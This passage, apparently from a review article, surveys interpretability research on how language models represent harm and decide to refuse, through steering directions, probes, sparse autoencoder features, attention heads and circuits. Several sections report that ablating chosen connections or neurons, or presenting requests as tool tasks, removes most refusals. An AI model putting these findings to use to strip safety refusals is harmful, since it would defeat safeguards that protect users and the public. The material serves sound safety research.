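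At each position, Zhao and colleagues formed two groups of activations, one from harmful prompts that the model refused and one from harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which group the activations for the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmless prompts that the model refused were closer to the harmless group, and harmful prompts that it answered were closer to the harmful group. At the end of the template, the mistakes were instead closer to the group that had received the same response, so refused harmless prompts were closer to the harmful group. As they acknowledge, this could also mean that the model had come to classify those harmless prompts as harmful by the end of the template.

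Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not use refusal rates to distinguish the two. Instead, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with the instruction "Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". The table shows the typical answers.

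| Request in the question | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | none | No |
| Make a cake | add harm direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | none | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | subtract harm direction | No |
| Make a bomb | add refusal direction | No |

The harm direction can't simply be a signal to decline, because adding it changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The evidence is weaker for the paper's other claim, that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. "No" can mean that the request is harmless, but it is also a natural way to decline. So when the refusal direction changes the answer about the bomb to "No", the model may now judge the request harmless, or it may just be declining.

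A reader of the LessWrong version, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked what would happen if the model weren't told to choose between two answers. According to the reply, the steered model sometimes ignored the question and declined, and sometimes still answered with something like "No". This is consistent with the steering direction causing refusal. Neutral answer labels such as A and B, swapped between trials, would make a cleaner test.

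Attempts to repeat the result in other models have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reversed 23% in an initial test but none in a stricter test that included random directions of the same size.

### Whether recognising harm leads to refusal

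If the two steps are separate, a stronger harm signal should change how a model understands a prompt without always making it refuse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tested this in three models. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts, both in the intact model ("on") and with the attention heads most important for refusal disabled ("off"). They trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in the "off" state, where the refusal signal should be missing, and used it as the harm direction. The refusal direction came from a difference of differences:

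$$(x_{\text{harmful, on}} - x_{\text{harmful, off}}) - (x_{\text{harmless, on}} - x_{\text{harmless, off}})$$

The first bracket contains the refusal signal and any side effects of disabling the heads. The second contains only the side effects, so subtracting it should leave the refusal signal. This works only if disabling the heads removes the whole signal and has the same side effects on both kinds of prompt.

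They then added the harm direction while the models responded to 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to silence someone. The table shows how often the models interpreted a prompt in a harmful sense and how they then responded.

| Model | Harmful interpretation | Of these, refused | Of these, answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
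| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Without the added direction, Mistral interpreted 27% of the prompts in a harmful sense and Qwen 8%, and neither model refused any of them. Only Llama clearly shows recognition without refusal. In Mistral and Qwen, a harmful interpretation nearly always led to a refusal, so the two steps may be distinct but are closely linked.

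Even the Llama result may depend on the prompts. Half of them asked for a story, and adding the harm direction made the stories dark. In Wu and colleagues' examples, Llama did refuse when the prompt asked for advice. A model can recognise the menace in a grim story without refusing, because a grim story is not a harmful request.

In a second test, they increased the harm signal up to twentyfold after disabling the refusal heads, and the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This suggests that the harm signal needs those heads to cause a refusal, but it is little evidence of what the signal does in an intact model.

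Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the connection between recognising harm and refusing by weakening signs of harm. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found the features that most affected refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They called the features common to all seven categories refusal features (7 in Gemma, 10 in Llama) and treated the rest as harm features.

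Reversing and strengthening the harm features lowered the activation of the refusal features at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of 100 times as many features lowered it by 5% and 19%. The probability of opening the reply with "I" also fell much more than with the random features. In another test, Yeo and colleagues kept the refusal features at their original values and changed only the harm features. Llama still refused in most cases, which is consistent with harm features acting mainly through refusal features. Changing the harm features had a larger effect in Gemma, where they suspect that harm features also influence refusal directly.

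However, these labels may be wrong. A feature that responds to every kind of harm would appear in all seven sets, so this method would label it a refusal feature. A feature specific to one category might just represent a topic, such as drugs or violence. The search also began with features close to the refusal direction, so it would have missed any harm feature far from that direction.

A model can also move from recognising harm to refusing while it writes its reply. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They added a harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network. This made a refusal token more likely in the prediction read from layer 10, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. When they added the direction again for every new token, the model refused 65% of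 the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful cases. A search confined to one pass over the prompt would have missed most of this effect.

### Which information refusal depends on

A model might refuse because a request seems harmful, or because it seems wrong in some broader sense. Reblitz-Richardson tried to separate these in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 42 pairs of matched requests. In one pair, for example, the user wants help either to embezzle an employer's funds or to manage them honestly. The experiment copied activations from one request to the other, but only along $k$ directions associated with moral content. It measured the share of the full effect that this restricted patch reproduced:

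$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of patching } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of patching all directions}}$$

| Moral directions patched | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Patching more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Patching the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm, most of which lies outside the model's moral content.

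The contrast is uncertain because there were only 42 pairs, and the 95% interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured a refusal score inside the model rather than actual refusals. OLMo refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in a related set. That low rate may be specific to these mildly worded requests, since the OLMo 3 7B assistant rarely gave unsafe answers when Latif and colleagues tested it on SORRY-Bench.

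The other three models in the study do not all behave like OLMo. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of patch at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal and harm alone reproduced 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether Qwen resembles OLMo or Llama.

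The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, is only correlational. During its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. Its decision could still change after the prompt ended. The model refused all seven harmless requests tested when the experimenter inserted reasoning that portrayed them as harmful. Llama seems to decide much earlier. Patching in harmful content at layer 16 made refusal more likely, but patching in harmless content had a clear effect at earlier layers and not at layer 16.

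Separating the steps also helps describe what fine-tuning changed. OLMo's moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training barely moved them. The aligned model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model. The LessWrong post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harm directions from late in pretraining could steer the finished model modestly, while those from any stage after pretraining steered it much better. Both results fit the comparisons of base and aligned models, which suggest that some parts were inherited from pretraining and others were built afterwards.

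### The same request through a tool

Many models can call tools, which are functions for actions such as changing a file or querying a database. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight models responded to the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and as tasks to perform with tools. All eight refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 78% for Gemma-4-12B. Much of the drop occurred as soon as the tools were visible, even when the prompt told the model to respond in ordinary prose.

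The models still had the information about harm. A harm direction calculated from conversations separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. But with tools, the models needed a higher harm score before they refused. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than without them.

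Suppose a model gives a request a harm score of 5 both in conversation and with tools, but its threshold for refusing is 3 in conversation and 6 with tools. It recognises the harm equally well in both settings but refuses only in conversation. An experimenter who compared the two settings and searched for a missing harm signal would not find one, because only the refusal threshold differs.

However, recognition differed somewhat between the two settings. Rodríguez and colleagues selected neurons in late MLP blocks that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. They then replaced these neurons' activations with their averages on harmless requests. In all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, this weakened a setting's harm signal more when applied to its own neurons than to the other setting's. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent result.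 Tools therefore seem to change both how these models compute the harm signal and how much harm it takes to make them refuse.

Part of the gap may come from how the responses were scored. Compliance in tool use was measured by checking for the relevant tool calls, while a judge model scored compliance in conversations. The harm score also came from the last position before the reply, where the harm and refusal directions were very similar, so it may partly have measured refusal.

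### Topic, wording and geometry

Like a refusal direction, a harm direction can pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were almost perfect on prompts from the same collections they were trained on. They then rewrote the harmful prompts with harmless content in the same form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on AdvBench, correctly classified only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When they paraphrased these prompts and kept the harmless meaning, the probe was right 96% of the time. Simple word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original prompts.

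This shows that a probe can learn phrasing when phrasing is enough to separate its training prompts. The model may still have a signal for meaning that the probe didn't need. Bosco and Srinivasan tested Falcon-Mamba on prompts where a probe limited to surface features was near chance (AUROC 0.54), and their harm probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues checked the topics behind their 11 refusal directions and found that each kind of refusal covered many subjects. The largest subject, violence and weapons, made up 12% of the prompts. A single topic is therefore unlikely to explain the directions, but wording still might.

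The causal tests do not fully rule out this objection either. If the direction that changed "No" to "Certainly" represented alarming wording, adding it could also make the model classify a cake recipe as dangerous. Matched pairs like those for OLMo are less open to this objection because the two requests share most of their words.

The angle between the harm and refusal directions is even harder to interpret, because it depends heavily on where researchers measure the two directions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues.

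| Study | Model | Positions of the harm and refusal directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 | end of instruction; end of template | about 0.1 |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | end of instruction; end of template | highest near layer 12, near 0 in late layers |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B | prompt; reply | 0.10 or less at every layer |
| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | end of instruction; later refusal signal | 0.16 |
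| Reblitz-Richardson | GPT-OSS-20B | both at end of instruction | 0.98 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | several models | both at end of prompt | 0.76–0.97 of the maximum that noise allows |

The similarity is high where both directions come from one position and low where they come from different ones. Models refuse most harmful prompts, so at a single position the two contrasts may capture much the same difference. Wu and colleagues found a strongly negative similarity, about −0.9, in early layers, but their method may have produced some of it. Their difference of differences can be rearranged as

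$$(x_{\text{harmful, on}} - x_{\text{harmless, on}}) - (x_{\text{harmful, off}} - x_{\text{harmless, off}})$$

and the second bracket is the contrast that defines their harm direction, here with a minus sign.

A low similarity between the harm and refusal directions doesn't show that the two steps are independent. In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal, yet adding it throughout the reply caused refusals. Later layers can turn a signal along one direction into a signal along another. Wollschläger and colleagues, for example, found perpendicular directions that affected each other in later layers. The best evidence for two steps is therefore that changing each direction has a different effect on behaviour, whatever the angle between them.

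That evidence is stronger for some model families than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused few of the prompts it had come to interpret as harmful, which is consistent with its refusals depending on more than harm. But a stronger harm signal made Qwen2.5-7B refuse almost every time, though its refusals may also depend on other factors.

### What a claim about location has to specify

Anyone who claims to have located refusal now needs to say which step they mean. Asking a model about a request, as well as giving it the request directly, can help to separate the candidates. If a component has only one of these roles, changing it should have the following effects:

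| Role of the component | Asked whether the request is harmful | Given the request |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm | the answer changes | the model may start or stop refusing |
| Decides whether to refuse | the answer stays the same | the model starts or stops refusing |
| Words the refusal | the answer stays the same | the model still refuses, in different words |

The claim also has to specify the token positions and whether they belong to the prompt, the model's reasoning or its reply. It should say what the contrasting prompts had in common, so that readers can judge whether topic or wording explains the result. Llama-3.1-8B can recognise harm in a request and refuse it in conversation but not with tools, so a location found in one model and format has to be tested again in any other.

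## Neurons, attention heads and circuits that carry refusal

Researchers have also looked for refusal in individual attention heads and neurons, and more recently in the connections between components, because a refusal direction does not show which components write to it or read from it. A single layer contains thousands of neurons and often dozens of attention heads that do different things.

### Six heads in Llama 2

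In 2023, Arditi and Obeso made one of the earliest attempts to locate refusal inside a model, using Llama-2 7B Chat. They wrote 16 requests for instructions to make something dangerous and 16 for something harmless, such as a pie, with identical wording apart from the object. They measured refusal as the model's score for the token "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". They then copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones and looked for places where this increased the difference.

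Copying early activations at the object's tokens predictably had the effect of replacing the pie with a bomb, and copying late activations at the last token predictably replaced the model's answer. But copying activations at a bracket in the chat template, in layers 5 to 15, also caused refusals. The model declined to explain how to make a pie, so its response had changed but the topic had not. Most of this effect came from attention in layers 5 to 10, and six heads contributed the most. Copying the output of those six heads made the model warn against pies with illegal ingredients, and doubling that output made it refuse outright.

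However, Arditi reported that the model still strongly refused harmful prompts with the six heads disabled, and concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal. Subtracting the heads' average signal from the residual stream did stop refusals. Both results make sense if other heads write a similar signal, because subtraction cancels the signal whichever head wrote it.

According to Yu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues showed that a small set of attention heads carries refusal and that disabling them is enough to remove it. This need not contradict the earlier result, because the six heads that can start a refusal may be only some of the heads that normally contribute to one.

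### Neurons that respond differently after safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched the MLP blocks instead. They trained Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then used DPO to make each one safer. They ran the versions from before and after DPO on the same text and gave each neuron $i$ a change score:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{after}}(t) - a_i^{\text{before}}(t)\big)^2}$$

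Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ of the reply. If a neuron's activations on four tokens were 1, 1, 2 and 2 before DPO and 1, 1, 2 and 6 after, its score would be $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$.

Chen and colleagues tested the neurons with the highest scores by copying their activations from the safer version into the earlier version at each new token as the earlier version wrote replies. Copying 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect. Repeated runs of the method found essentially the same neurons.

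The 90% figure seems to come from dividing one safety score by another, which makes the recovery look more complete than it was. On the BeaverTails benchmark, where lower scores are safer, Gemma scored −8.2 before DPO, −12.6 with the copied neurons and −13.6 after DPO. Dividing −12.6 by −13.6 gives 93%, but the same calculation gives 60% for the model before any neurons were copied. The table instead shows how much of the gap between the scores before and after DPO the copied neurons closed, which is how faithfulness is calculated.

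| Model | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 71% |

These are still large effects for about one neuron in twenty. But the training method limited where the effect could be, because Chen and colleagues used a form of DPO that could only rescale activations inside the MLP blocks, so that each neuron would keep its meaning. Attention weights could not change, so the safety gain had to start in the MLP blocks. Ordinary safety fine-tuning might have changed some attention heads as well. In addition, the scores measure how unsafe a reply is, so a harmless answer counts as much as a refusal.

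Many of the safety neurons were also among the most important neurons for helpfulness, but the two abilities needed different activations. When Chen and colleagues set the shared neurons to the values that helpfulness training produced, safety got worse, and using the values from safety training made helpfulness worse. The words that the top safety neurons promote most strongly were unrelated to safety. Wei and colleagues similarly found that many of the weights refusal depends on are ones the model needs for other tasks.

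### Features that become active when others are removed

Methods that look for components that are active, or whose activations change, will miss any that stay inactive in normal use. Prakash and colleagues found signs of such components in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal would end a refusal, and found 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama across all their prompts.

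Many of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, had zero activation on the prompts used to select them. Removing them still helped end refusal, although removing a feature that is already at zero should change nothing. When the experimenters removed only the active features, the number of prompts on which refusal ended fell from about 600 to 372 out of 861 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

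Changing the example with components A, B and C shows how a normally inactive component can matter. Suppose that on harmful prompts A is normally 3 and B equals $3 - A$, so B is normally 0. With C at 1, the refusal score is 3, which is above 2, so the model refuses. If an experimenter removes A, B rises to 3 and the score stays the same. Removing B alone also leaves the score at 3, but removing both lowers it to 0. A continuous measure could detect the loss of either A or B in the original example, but it detects neither loss here.

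The positions where the silent features became active raise doubts about what they do. In Llama, once the experimenters had removed the active features, 74% of the silent ones became active on the fixed tokens around the request, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request, so its activations are the same for every prompt and contain no information about the request. The silent features may have become active there because removing many others disturbed the network generally, rather than because a second detector of harm took over.

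The evidence is better for Gemma, where the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens. Prakash and colleagues raised the activation of these features on the starting token and asked about the benefits of meditation. Gemma's output described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher activations it became a refusal. In Llama, the same test produced broken sentences that repeated the word "no".

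As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed equal numbers of random active features, which ended refusal on no prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma. This shows that the selected features matter for refusal, but not whether removing random features would also activate inactive ones. The list of selected features is also uncertain, because the paper cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features.

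### Tracing a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features does not explain what each one contributes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining this by tracing individual refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features, many with readable meanings, in place of the MLP neurons. For a given prompt and output token, they then graphed how strongly each feature promoted or suppressed the others. They removed the weaker connections and grouped similar features by hand.

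For the question "How do I make a bomb?", they traced backwards from the "I" that opened the refusal and found this chain:

1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons.
2. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb.
3. Those features activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, these activate features for harmful requests and refusals.
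5. The features for harmful requests and refusals make "I" more likely.

In the graph, recognizing the danger and moving towards refusal are separate steps. If the graph is right, the same sentence would promote refusal less outside a conversation, because step 4 would lack one of its inputs.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the link between steps 2 and 4 in another conversation, where the model had written the word "bomb" in its own reply without refusing. Its features for making a bomb were not active at that point. When they activated one of these features there, at ten times the strength it later reached, the features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. The link therefore seems to be causal, although the test needed an activation well outside the normal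 range.

They also drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and found several dozen features that were repeatedly influential. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, fed into more general features for harmful requests in conversations. A LessWrong post, *finding features causally upstream of refusal*, reports a similar pattern. It measured how sensitive the refusal direction was to activations in early layers, and for a prompt about hugging it found an influential feature for sexual content.

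Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to the general features. As evidence, they report that sets of features trained only on pretraining text included very few refusal features. But pretraining text contains relatively few refusals, so such a set might lack these features even if the model had them. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model would give stronger evidence.

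Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different mechanism to refuse questions it cannot answer. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Asking which sport Michael Jordan plays activates these familiarity features, so the model answers "Basketball". An unknown name, Michael Batkin, does not activate them, and the model apologises. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, so the circuit they found is incomplete.

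A harmful request therefore has to switch safety refusal on, while a familiar name has to switch knowledge refusal off. Son and colleagues found that the directions for these two kinds of refusal were quite similar in other models. The two circuits could therefore write to a shared direction even though they work differently.

The replacement model leaves several parts of a refusal unexplained. It does not reproduce the original activations exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. It also keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph can show what a head passed on but not why the head attended to that token. Because the graph contains only active features, it cannot explain why a refusal failed to occur.

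The attention patterns missing from the graph can determine whether the model refuses. In one reply, Claude began to comply, then switched to refusing at the start of a new sentence, with the word "However". When the experimenters set the features for a new sentence to zero but kept the attention patterns fixed, the model refused more directly, mostly without "However". When they also let the attention patterns change, it continued to comply. Part of the mechanism behind this refusal therefore worked by changing where the heads attended. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes.

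### Connections that write the refusal signal

In an open model, researchers can directly test the connection between two components, meaning the contribution that one component's output makes to the other's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can change that contribution and leave the rest of the input alone.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose refusal direction they measured at layer 15. They compared normal runs on harmful prompts with runs in which they removed the direction from every layer. They looked for connections before layer 15 that could rebuild the signal along the direction. Of 260,956 candidates, 699 were enough to restore 98.8% of the signal when only they kept their normal values, and disabling them removed 93.9% of it.

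To test whether these changes affect refusal through the refusal direction or in some other way, they disabled a larger set, the 3,000 highest-ranked connections from the same search. They then restored only the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15, at every token of the prompt.

| Condition | Log-odds of opening with a refusal |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 selected connections disabled | −9.73 |
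| Matched random connections disabled (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected connections disabled, coordinate restored | 4.10 |
| Selected connections disabled, all of layer 15 restored | 4.94 |

Restoring the coordinate recovered

$$\frac{4.10 - (-9.73)}{4.94 - (-9.73)} \approx 94.2\%$$

of the loss, with a 95% interval of 90.7% to 97.6%. Nearly all the effect of these connections on the opening of the reply therefore passes through one number per token. In written replies, disabling the connections reduced the refusal rate from 93.8% to 20.3%.

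This is strong evidence about how the signal travels once it exists, but weaker evidence about how the model recognises harm. Suppose an early head detects the word "defamatory" and does not depend on the refusal direction. Its inputs are the same whether or not the experimenter removes the direction, so the connections that feed it get little or no credit in the comparison. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu similarly caution that the circuit recovers the signal after a particular intervention, and that a harmful prompt may normally create it differently.

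The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers search for it. Combining the 699 connections with 10,000 later ones gave a path from the prompt to the reply with a faithfulness of 85.6%. A search for a complete path that didn't use the refusal direction as a halfway point needed 21,605 connections to reach 86.5%. Both circuits pass a threshold of 85% for the same behaviour, but the second is about twice as large. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single direction or component that gave clean control over refusal, and concluded that the decision is distributed.

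### Why a steering circuit may not be the usual one

*What Drives Representation Steering?* examines which connections carry a steering vector's effect from the layer where the vector is added through to the model's reply. The experimenters compared steered and unsteered runs of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on the same text. Wherever the two runs favoured different next tokens, they estimated how much each later connection contributed to the change. To reach a faithfulness of 0.85, they needed about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The remaining connections transmitted almost none of the effect.

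For Gemma and Llama, researchers repeated the circuit search with three steering vectors, one computed as a difference of means and two trained by different methods. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections. A circuit found with one vector also worked well for the others, while random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1.

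These circuits may still differ from the one that produces refusal without steering. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 2. On a harmful prompt, several attention heads add 4 to the score directly. An MLP block reads the activation along a direction at layer 10, which is 1, and adds 1 more. On a harmless prompt, all these values are 0. If an experimenter adds 5 along the direction, the MLP block raises the harmless prompt's score to 5 and the model refuses. A search for the steering circuit then finds the MLP block, with a faithfulness of 1. But on a harmful prompt without steering, the block supplies only a fifth of the score, and the model would still refuse without it.

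Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a case of this with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A circuit of 2,998 connections transmitted 92% of the effect of steering along a sycophancy direction. They then instructed the model to be sycophantic in one run and not to be in another, and swapped parts of the activations between the two. Swapping only the coordinate along the direction removed 30% of the difference between the runs, swapping everything else removed 49%, and swapping the whole state removed 81%. The direction and its circuit can therefore control sycophancy, but most of the difference produced by the instructions lies outside that direction.

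Refusal seems to depend more heavily on its direction. In the same model, removing the refusal coordinate only at layer 15, with no other steering, lowered the log-odds of a refusal on harmful prompts from 4.94 to −4.06. This shows that the model normally uses the coordinate, but the connections through which it does so could still differ from those that carry the effect of steering. Steering at every token of the reply affects positions where an ordinary refusal may need no further signal, and a strong vector can activate components that a normal prompt does not.

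Attention may be one of the differences. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, holding all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.8%, so steering mostly changed what the heads passed on, not which tokens they attended to. When Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to refusing halfway through a reply, however, the refusal depended on the attention patterns. The models and situations were too different for a direct comparison, but freezing attention during ordinary refusals in the same three models could provide one.

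### A small part that refuses by itself

Yu and colleagues took a more direct approach in October 2026 and asked whether a small part of a model could refuse with most of the rest switched off. They kept the weights fixed and trained a mask, a set of on-off switches for the neurons, to divide the MLP blocks into a selected part and a remainder. The loss was

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{refuse}}(\text{selected part}) + L_{\text{comply}}(\text{remainder}) + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

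Here $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is small when the selected part, running without the remainder, assigns high probability to refusals. $L_{\text{comply}}$ is small when the remainder, running without the selected part, assigns high probability to compliant answers. The last term keeps the selected part small. The search used 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and selected less than 1% of the neurons.

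The table shows refusal rates on two sets of harmful prompts that the search had not used.

| Model | BeaverTails: whole model | BeaverTails: selected part alone | HarmBench: whole model | HarmBench: selected part removed | HarmBench: random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 100% | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35% | 100% | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 100% | 36% | 1% | 42% |

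Yu and colleagues conclude that base models already contain a weak refusal circuit. We can learn little about base models from their Mistral result, because the appendix shows that they used the instruction-tuned version. Their figure of "less than 1%" covers only the MLP neurons. The selected part also ran with every attention head and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which together make up about 30% of the weights in Llama-3-8B.

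The selected part refuses far more often than the model it came from. There are two possible explanations. The rest of the network may normally suppress refusal, so an existing refusal mechanism has more effect when the rest is switched off. Or the search may have created a new one. Choosing which of about a million neurons to switch off is a form of training, even if no weights change, and here the training rewarded refusal. A network with 99% of its MLP neurons switched off may do little except produce the replies that the search rewarded.

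Testing the selected part on harmless prompts would help separate these explanations, but Yu and colleagues report no such test, and the loss did not include any harmless prompts. If the selected part also refused the question about the benefits of yoga, it would be generating refusals without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If it answered that question and still refused the harmful requests, it would be much more likely to contain a real mechanism.

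The removal results are better evidence that the selected neurons matter in the intact model. Removing them ended nearly all of the models' existing refusals, while removing the same number of random neurons had a smaller effect or none. Yu and colleagues also found that safety training worked better when they confined it to the selected neurons than to random ones. But the search chose these neurons partly so that the rest of the model would comply without them, which gave them an advantage over random neurons. Wang and Veitch showed that an optimised edit for truthfulness can succeed at randomly chosen attention heads, so success after optimisation is weak evidence of location. A fairer control would run the same search with a different target, such as answering every prompt with a remark about the weather. If 1% of the neurons could also produce that behaviour, the 100% refusal rate would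 reflect the power of the search more than the location of refusal.

### How 26% and 90% overlap can both be right

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on the same model, the selected parts overlapped by only 26% on average, although each could refuse by itself. This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 90% between steering circuits, but some of the difference comes from the way the two studies measure overlap. Yu and colleagues use the Jaccard index, whereas *What Drives Representation Steering?* divides the shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit, not by all the connections in either one. For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard index $J$ corresponds to an overlap of

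$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

on the other measure. An index of 0.26 therefore becomes 41%, while an overlap of 90% would be a Jaccard index of 0.82. Two random sets that each contained 1% of the neurons would share about 1% of their members, so even the lower figure suggests a common core.

The remaining gap arises because the studies counted different things. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons but has only one connection to any later component. Two searches could each select 100 neurons in the same block and have none in common. Both sets could still send their output through the same connection, so a count of connections would show 100% overlap.

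The studies also differ in what they repeated. The steering experiments changed the vector but added it at the same layer and ranked the connections with the same method. Their 90% overlap shows that different vectors use much the same pathways. Yu and colleagues repeated a search that can end at any set of neurons with a low enough loss, so their 26% overlap shows that many sets can meet the same goal. When they instead started each search from the result for the previous training checkpoint, successive results overlapped by 78% to 98%. Some of that agreement must come from the starting point, because a search that begins near a good solution is unlikely to move far from it.

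Both figures could therefore be true of the same model, because refusal could pass between the same blocks even if different groups of neurons inside them produce it. Yu and colleagues' masks already record the layer and matrix of every selected neuron. Counting the selected neurons in each block and comparing the counts across independent searches would show whether the searches find the same blocks, even if they select different neurons.

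## Whether training can put refusal in a known place

The argument that a loss function does not determine the mechanism assumes that training can change any weight. Developers can avoid that assumption by choosing a small part of the network in advance and letting safety fine-tuning change only that part. They then know before training where every change will be. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and the results show how much knowing where the changes are helps to locate refusal.

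### Confining training to a circuit

Yu and colleagues call their version Safety Circuit Alignment. It begins with the refusal circuit that their mask search finds before safety training, which contains between 0.3% and 1% of the rows in the MLP matrices. Training then has four steps:

1. Freeze all the original weights, including every attention weight.
2. Add a trainable adjustment to each MLP matrix, and multiply it by a mask that lets through only the rows in the circuit.
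3. Run the whole network on a training example and compute the usual loss, for either supervised fine-tuning or DPO.
4. Update the adjustment and repeat.

For a weight matrix $W$, the result is

$$W' = W + M B A$$

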